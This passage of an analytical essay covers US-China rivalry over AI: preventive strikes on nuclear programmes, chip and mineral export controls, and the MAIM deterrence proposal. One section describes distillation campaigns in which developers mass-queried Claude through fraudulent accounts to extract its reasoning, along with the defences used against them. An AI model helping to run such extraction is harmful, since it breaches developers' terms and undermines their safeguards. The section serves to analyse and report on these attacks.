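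On February 28, 2026 the two countries attacked again, and this time the war lasted months. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) reported that two months in, American intelligence still put the estimate at about a year. The IAEA's assessment in June was also much as before, according to Reuters (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, saw much greater damage, as Vilches Arguello (2026) summarises in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Its analysts concentrated on weaponisation, the work of turning uranium into a usable bomb, and on the deaths of the people who knew how to do it. Those losses could be serious even if the uranium survived.

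Trump justified the 2026 attack by saying that he had to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but his intelligence chief had written that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason, that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear work. If that was the real motive, Iran's growing power to retaliate brought the attack forward, as the example predicts when *q* is rising.

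Iran retaliated by attacking Israel, American bases and oil tankers. A framework agreement in June did not hold, and by November Trump was inclined to resume bombing after the New Year, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. Ray Takeyh writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that Israeli policymakers call this pattern "mowing the grass", meaning strikes that gain time but have to be repeated.

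In October 2026 the IAEA said that it had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the bombed Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). That 16-month delay is much longer than the first estimates, but those described how fast Iran could recover if it tried. The agency has not been able to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It also doesn't know the location of a new enrichment plant that its inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, as Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports.

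Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), an article from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, describes growing calls in Tehran, including from the clerical Assembly of Experts, to reconsider membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The strikes probably did delay an Iranian bomb, but they also left the attackers knowing less about the programme, which will make the next decision about whether to wait harder than the last.

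### Who attacks

These cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, so they may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested what predicted either. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor, with an estimated effect almost three times its standard error. Other researchers reproduced that result from the original data in 2020. States were also more likely to target highly autocratic rivals. Most of the actual attacks took place during wars already under way, according to a summary of the study on the politics site Good Authority.

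The most important finding for deterrence, reported in an earlier version of the paper (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of foreign condemnation kept states from attacking. A state that felt threatened enough would attack even if it expected severe consequences.

That seems too strong as a general rule. According to Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases, the military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and India held back from striking a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it expected condemnation. The dataset may understate deterrence because it includes attacks that governments only considered, and a threat of retaliation may stop a president from attacking even though it won't stop him from asking for a list of targets. The targets were also mostly weak, so the data contain little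 about what happens when the victim could do the attacker grave harm.

### What uncertainty does to the choice

Governments rarely know how close a rival is to getting a new weapon, and theorists disagree about whether this makes them more or less likely to attack. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. The state tolerates the programme until success seems imminent, then attacks if losing bargaining power would be worse than war. It can miss a breakthrough and fail to attack before the rival gets the bomb, or overestimate the rival's progress and start a war by mistake.

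The data fit the idea of waiting until late. Peacetime attacks were rare, but states attacked in about 6% of the cases where intelligence put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9% where it was further off, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. States were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the near cases. The model also implies that better monitoring can backfire, because a side that can see how little progress its rival has made will relax, which gives the rival an opening.

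Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start one step earlier, with the rival's decision to arm. If the stronger side could see everything, the rival would not start, because starting would bring an attack. Suppose that a new weapon is worth 10 to the rival and costs 2 to develop, and that being caught means losing the weapon and a further 5. With a chance *d* of being caught, the programme is worth (1 − *d*) × 10 − 2 − *d* × 5. If discovery is certain, that is −7, so the rival does not arm and there is no war. Once *d* falls below about 53%, the programme is worth starting. The stronger side can work this out too, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which no active nuclear weapons programme was found.

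The two theories concern different kinds of uncertainty. In 1949 the Americans knew that a Soviet programme existed but not when it would succeed, which encouraged them to wait. Their doubts in 2003 about whether Iraq had really given up its programme encouraged them to attack. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than they would if they could foresee each shift exactly.

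Waiting also affects whether the two sides can make a deal. In another paper, Bas and Coe find that a state is most likely to give up a nuclear programme early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the state has more to give up, so a state that expects one will turn down smaller offers in the meantime. In 1994, for instance, the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme and then made a deal that halted it for a time. A leader that always waits until the last moment may therefore encourage its rivals to hold out for a better deal.

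### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal and the debate over China as signs that leaders who fear a rival's superintelligence may turn to preventive action. But the United States held back both times, so these cases are at least as good an argument that it would wait again.

Some lessons from the nuclear record apply to AI. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was a civilian site under international inspection, so the commercial purpose of most data centres may not protect them either. The stronger side could also misjudge how long its lead will last, as the Americans did before the Soviet test of 1949. That error would do more damage now, because the American monopoly lasted four years and the lead in AI is only about six months.

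A state that wanted to wait until the last moment to strike would struggle to tell when that moment had come. A nuclear test is public, and a programme needs large amounts of enriched uranium or plutonium before it can carry one out. AI has no agreed equivalent, and companies already keep some models private. The best time to attack might be before a model finishes training, because afterwards its owner can copy it to other sites within hours, which nobody can do with uranium. An AI project is in this way like the Osirak reactor before it started up, and a state that believed a rival's next model would be decisive would feel the same urgency to strike that Israel did.

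The fall in cost from 6 to 2 is also more plausible for AI than for nuclear weapons. Having the bomb did not make it much easier to find Soviet laboratories. A leader in AI might get steadily better at breaking into its rival's networks. If its models also speed up its own research, it has good reason to wait, and the follower has equally good reason to keep it from waiting.

Bas and Coe discuss a precedent for that situation. In 1967 neither Israel nor Egypt had a nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to getting one, which gave Egypt a motive to attack first. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. One interpretation, which many historians dispute, is that Israel began the Six-Day War partly because it expected Egypt to attack Dimona. The United States and China are in a comparable position today, since neither has superintelligence and the United States seems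 more likely to get it first.

Both countries can already destroy each other's cities, which Egypt and Israel could not do in 1967. States have considered attacking the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, but Fuhrmann's survey contains only one actual attempt, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed. Open attacks on AI projects are therefore much less likely than sabotage like Stuxnet. A delay of a few months did not change much for Iran, but it could erase most of a six-month lead between two AI developers.

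## Withholding chips, minerals and models

Most of the harm the United States and China have done to each other over AI has come from refusing to sell things. The American government withholds chips, and China has responded by withholding minerals that go into chips and weapons. American developers try to withhold their models, but Chinese developers copy them. Both sides have made several moves since 2022, and the dates are known, so these disputes are the best evidence of what a leader and a follower do when they can hurt each other.

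### The first rounds, 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making chips for China that fell just below the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to those chips, to foreign offices of Chinese companies, and to sales to the Middle East.

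In 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. A licence requirement is a mild form of retaliation, because the government can still approve every sale. The United States did not relax its own export controls in response.

The next exchange was faster and harsher. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security put 140 organisations on its Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American goods without a licence. It also restricted more chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. The stated aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. China retaliated the next day, according to Money.bg's *В отговор на ограниченията за чиповете*. It banned exports to the United States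 of dual-use items (with both civilian and military uses) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, and tightened its checks on graphite.

China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but mines only 36% of its antimony, according to US government estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China's minerals ban therefore did much more harm for some materials than for others.

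Washington still did not back down. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May, days before it was due to take effect, because officials thought it would hold back American companies, not as a favour to Beijing. They did not replace it until November 2026, and in the meantime Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore.

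### The autumn of 2025

The most serious exchange grew out of a trade war that had started over other issues. President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in early 2025, at first over fentanyl, and China replied with tariffs of its own. In April, China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. It was slow to grant licences, and supply chains around the world suffered, according to The Nation's *China escalates rare earth controls to include mining technologies* (2025). Tariffs were heading towards 150% before the two governments paused to negotiate, Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* reports.

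On September 29 Washington extended its blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of companies already on it. Before that, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule extremely harmful and promised to defend Chinese companies, as BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025) reported.

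China acted ten days later. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes six announcements on October 9, covering five more rare earths, the technology for processing them, and lithium batteries. The most aggressive part applied outside China, where certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence from December if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. One dollar's worth would be enough to require a licence for a $1,000 part. Beijing said it would judge exports for chips and for AI with military potential case by case, which in principle gave it some control over the hardware used for American AI.

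Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from November. On October 30, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), China suspended the October controls for a year, promised general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. It also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule, halved the fentanyl tariff to 10% and dropped the threatened 100% tariff.

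China made Washington withdraw its latest move, but the American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force. The withdrawal was still a retreat by the leader in AI, and The Business Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to bring it about.

### Why a follower in AI can hit back elsewhere

A country can be behind in AI and still control something the leader needs. China's strength in rare earths comes mainly from its refineries and magnet factories. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Opening mines elsewhere does not help much while the ore still has to go to China for processing.

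The American armed forces are especially exposed to Chinese restrictions on minerals. One study found antimony, gallium, germanium or tungsten in more than 28,000 components across nearly 1,400 weapons systems, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*. The restrictions have already lengthened the wait for some parts.

*The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 China Focus essay by Charlie Andrade, takes three conditions for effective economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The side applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade uses these conditions to explain why American pressure on China has failed, but they also explain why Chinese pressure worked in October 2025.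 The United States had no other large source of refined rare earths, and China's most urgent demand was the suspension of a rule only weeks old. Through its chip controls, the United States is asking China to accept second place in a technology it considers vital, and no penalty Washington can impose is likely to achieve that.

But this leverage shrinks as the buyer becomes able to supply itself. Suppose a buyer under a ban loses 10 a year until it has built its own supply, which takes five years. A buyer that has not started building would lose 50, so it would make a concession worth 30 to avoid the ban. A buyer that started three years ago would lose only 20, so it would refuse. Every threat also gives the buyer a reason to start building. The supplier may then decide to use its leverage while it still has some, much as a declining state may attack before its odds get worse.

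This process is slow for minerals. The Pentagon has put about $174 million into a gallium plant in Australia, but contractors say qualifying a new source can take up to two years. UA.News reports that yttrium oxide from outside China cost 60% more than the general price. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most waivers for Chinese minerals from January 1. Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says officials have since told big contractors that they can still get waivers in urgent cases, because suppliers could not otherwise deliver missiles and ammunition. The IEA expects the magnet projects announced so far outside China to meet well under 20% of demand outside China even in 2035.

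America's hold over chips may not last as long as China's hold over minerals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) estimate that the main American and allied chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think the longer figure would require strict enforcement. They give little support for this range, and they acknowledge that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that part of their article.

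### The truce in 2026

Trump loosened the chip controls soon after Busan. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). China's retaliation may have contributed to the decision, but Nvidia had lobbied for the change for months. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials also worried that a complete ban was leading China to do without American chips.

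Chinese companies ordered about two million Nvidia H200 chips for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In January, the Chinese government told companies to buy H200s only when necessary, such as for university research. The wording was so severe that one source called it basically a ban, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared hidden weaknesses in the American chips, which had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its share (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

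Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, although it had just reported quarterly sales of $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China. The company gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

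Smaller trade restrictions continued despite the truce. In August 2026 China tightened export controls on drones and their parts, ordered a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a reply to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies.

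On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips, the biggest American move since Busan. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. They also need licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects of being smuggling routes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, so the rule is unlikely to have its full effect before February.

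China threatened countermeasures the next day "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But on November 24, after Trump and Xi met again, China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027. The rest of the truce runs until January 10.

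China has maintained some pressure throughout. Exporters still need licences, and sales to the American military remain forbidden, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A former official told The National that some American officials believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered" on minerals since Busan.

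On November 25 Washington announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that it could double them if talks collapsed. On November 30 Beijing announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, months after the United States had restricted foreign-made ones. Chinese companies ship 97% of the world's humanoid robots, but there is little sign that American industry depends on them. The first visible cost fell on China, as shares in the robot maker Unitree dropped by as much as 9.2%, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Also on November 30, American agencies warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China.

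### Copying a rival's model

Distillation lets a follower get around some of the chip controls, because the leader's computers do part of the work. A developer that wants its model to write better code might send a rival's model a million programming tasks, keep the solutions that pass their tests, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also try to extract the rival model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two other ways to use the stronger model: removing errors from the follower's training data, and grading the follower's model on its attempts at hard problems so that it learns which approaches work.

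Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the Chinese company's low-cost R1 model caused widespread surprise (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gave the first detailed public figures on distillation attacks. The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers who ran thousands of accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its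 traffic to it within 24 hours.

A later Anthropic report named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers (summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges in the later report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
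| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, but Infobae gives no figure |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers.

The growth suggests that public accusations did not deter anyone, although Anthropic may also have got better at detecting campaigns. Between the two reports, the White House sent federal agencies a memo accusing Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), and a House committee unanimously passed a bill to punish them. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had recorded, began after the memo and the committee vote.

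The threats became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and said that offenders might also go on the Entity List. American officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)). By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

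In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger joint accusation than the companies had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. Some of its details need care, since it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers those customers get, to make the copied data less useful. This is covert sabotage on a small scale, and honest customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

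Technical defences have had the clearest effect. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and began to charge for certain blocked requests. This is deterrence by denial, and it worked only partly against Zhipu, which tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. Zhipu still produced what the US government's testing centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released up to then (CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*). Anthropic expects distillers and developers to keep adapting to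 each other indefinitely, and has not yet seen a really sophisticated attempt to beat its new defences. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which its developer can hardly prevent.

How much the copying helps is uncertain. Anthropic has reasons to stress the damage, because it supports chip controls and competes with the companies it accuses. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text). A third of that would be about eight to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens used in one stage of training DeepSeek's R1, though CNAS says it would be larger by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek itself accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, or perhaps one to four billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. CNAS is more persuasive when it argues that competent companies would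 not go to such trouble for nothing. It also admits that a proper measurement would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Cutting off access

Cutting off a customer does little if the customer can get similar answers from another developer, and the leading American developers have different rules about Chinese customers. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong on condition that customers do not distil its models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In June 2026 OpenAI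 suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Alibaba's campaign against Claude continued into July.

American companies also withhold models from each other. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI for breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI told WIRED magazine that the ban was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have cut off Anthropic in return but apparently chose not to. The two companies were close to equal in capability, so neither needed the other's model much, and a second ban would have achieved little.

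Cutting off customers is expensive for the leader. Distillers pay for what they use, and Anthropic said it had turned down significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Chinese developers cannot retaliate by refusing to sell to Anthropic, because it does not currently depend on them for anything important.

### Giving models away

A follower can lower the price of what the leader sells by releasing an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without paying its developer, so the leader has to compete with a price close to the cost of electricity and chips, at least for work that does not need the very best model. The leader depends on high prices to pay for its next model, and it cannot cut anyone off from a model it does not control. Secrecy also loses some of its value, since researchers everywhere can study and adapt the open model.

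Dodge and Hochberg argue that Chinese companies train on American models and then deliberately release the results in a way that damages American companies' business. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. A year later, Nvidia had recovered and was the most valuable company in the world.

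Developers also release weights for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that few foreigners trust, and that cannot get enough chips to serve many customers, may gain users fastest by giving its model away. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says that Chinese open-weight models are becoming popular around the world as free and customisable alternatives to closed American ones (CNAS's *Sharper* (2026)). American developers also copy from Chinese models. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for one of its own models.

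An open release is seriously flawed as retaliation because nobody can take it back. China can suspend a minerals ban in exchange for a concession, but once people have downloaded Kimi K3, Moonshot can't offer to withdraw it. Releasing weights can therefore weaken a leading developer without giving it any reason to behave better.

### Did the chip controls work?

One reading is that the controls slowed China down. CNAS describes a "large and growing deficit in computing power". An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2026 that about 60% of China's leading models depended on Nvidia hardware, more than three years after the first controls. Chinese companies' efforts to get around the rules also support this reading. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips, to China.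 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found researchers using American models' answers partly to make up for scarce computing power, The Straits Times reported. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that large-scale distillation also needs many chips, so the controls limit it to some extent.

The other reading is that the controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency and so removed a restraint on it, because a threat to stop selling chips works only on a country that still buys them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly defended the H200 sales by arguing that Chinese companies dependent on American chips would have less reason to develop their own. After 2022 Nvidia lost its entire market share in China, while Huawei improved its AI chips enough that many customers found them usable. In 2025 Chinese chipmakers planned to triple the country's output of AI chips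 in 2026.

The American lead has shown no lasting trend since 2023, but this does not settle whether the controls work. If they had crippled Chinese AI, the lead should have grown steadily, but smuggling, rented chips and distillation all helped to limit it. Without the controls, the lead might have disappeared.

The H200 episode is more informative because Chinese companies and their government wanted different things. The companies tried to buy $54 billion worth of chips that were a generation old, which is hard to explain unless the controls were hurting them. The government turned most of those chips away, even though this would slow its own developers, because it did not want to depend on a supplier that had cut China off before. The controls probably slowed Chinese AI for several years, but they also gave Beijing a strong reason to refuse the dependence that might later have restrained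 it. Self-sufficiency had been a national goal since 2020, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS, who support the controls, argue that the United States should concentrate on chipmaking machines, because restricting them limits what China can produce for years. If they are right, American leverage could last much longer than the market for any particular chip. But restricting the machines would also threaten the industry that China is building to protect itself from such pressure, so it would probably provoke a stronger response than restricting chips.

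### Restraint or escalation

China's mild retaliation in 2023 and its narrower ban of December 2024 won no concessions. Washington backed down only in October 2025, when China threatened industries across the economy. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a small increase in what the attacker would lose hardly changed the decision and a large one reversed it. But this is only one case, and China was also under pressure, facing a 100% tariff when it agreed to suspend its controls.

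In the 13 months since Busan, neither side has brought back the measures it suspended there. China did not do so even after the November rule on rented chips, which could hurt Chinese AI developers more than the 2025 subsidiary rule would have. Both sides have felt free to act against each other in areas the truce does not cover, such as drones, robots and rented computing. Cold War strategists described a similar pattern, the *stability-instability paradox*, in which each side may feel safer starting minor conflicts because both fear a major one.

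Domestic politics can also weaken a threat of retaliation. Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, said that a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drove the November rule. If so, the officials who wrote it were thinking more about critics in Washington than about Beijing's likely response.

Each round has also produced new tools for the next. China's rules of October 2025 closely resembled American ones, including the treatment of foreign-made goods and a 50% test for subsidiaries. In April 2026 China issued Decree 835, which lets it punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions or export controls it considers improper, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026). An American company in China may now break Chinese law by obeying American law. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target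 supply chains* adds that other new rules are meant to keep foreign companies from moving their supply chains out of China. These rules would slow the search for substitutes and so prolong China's leverage.

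## Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Export controls slow a rival over years. A government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence would want something faster, such as sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of sabotage. The paper was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

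### The proposal

If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and because of the commitment problem, they could not rely on its promises to leave them in peace. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no major power would stand by while a rival tried to build superintelligence.

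Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that stopping a rival's AI project would be fairly easy. They say that training the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most developers is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

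The threatened response escalates in steps. The first is espionage, which the major powers already practise. The second is covert sabotage of the project's work, such as the Stuxnet attack at Natanz. The third is open cyberattacks, and the last is physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. A state would move to the next step only if its rival continued the project, so the early steps would also serve as warnings.

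MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, whereas mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, a state would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded, even without having been attacked itself. The leader is supposed to give up a bid for dominance because it expects the bid to fail, even if it doesn't know which rival would be responsible. The threatened act is a preventive attack, which Hendrycks and Khoja compared in September 2025 to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging now that the attackers have gone back to war.

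Several measures are meant to keep MAIM from leading to war. States would explain their escalation ladders in advance, talk regularly about red lines, and let rivals verify what their data centres are doing. They would also deliberately leave their AI projects, their most valuable technology, open to sabotage, so that a worried rival could stop a project without starting a war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers and, separately, that governments ought to strengthen it. A commenter on *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, objected that the three present what they want to happen as inevitable, in the hope of making it come true. The objection has some merit, but deterrence partly depends on expectations. If every government believed that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, fewer would make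 one.

### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney of IAPS divided the argument into three claims and gave his own estimate for each, which makes the argument easier to test. Each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true. In his scenario, the United States is in the lead and China is the saboteur, though the same reasoning would apply with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
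|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China will act against the American project and delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more. Doubts about each claim compound, so someone who gave all three 80% would put the chance that MAIM describes the world at only 51%.

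The first claim depends on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and on how well China could judge American progress. The second claim combines ability and willingness, which are better examined separately.

### Delay or denial

Delaney had earlier criticised MAIM with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that a nuclear strike is very likely to have its intended effect, while nobody has tried to stop an advanced AI project by force. Developers could rebuild data centres and move their training elsewhere, and a cyberattack alone might not stop them.

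*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this, models physical attacks on computing power. The model starts from forecasts of how much computing power each country will have and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed for a given level of AI. It then removes part of a country's computing power, recalculates both forecasts, and measures how much later that country reaches superintelligence.

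Destroying between half and nine-tenths of a country's existing computing power turned out to make little difference. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects its total to grow 2.5-fold a year, to 250 units after one year and 625 after two. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the supply of new chips intact. A year later the country has the 10 surviving units and 150 new ones, which puts it about six months behind schedule. After two years it has 535 units and is only two months behind.

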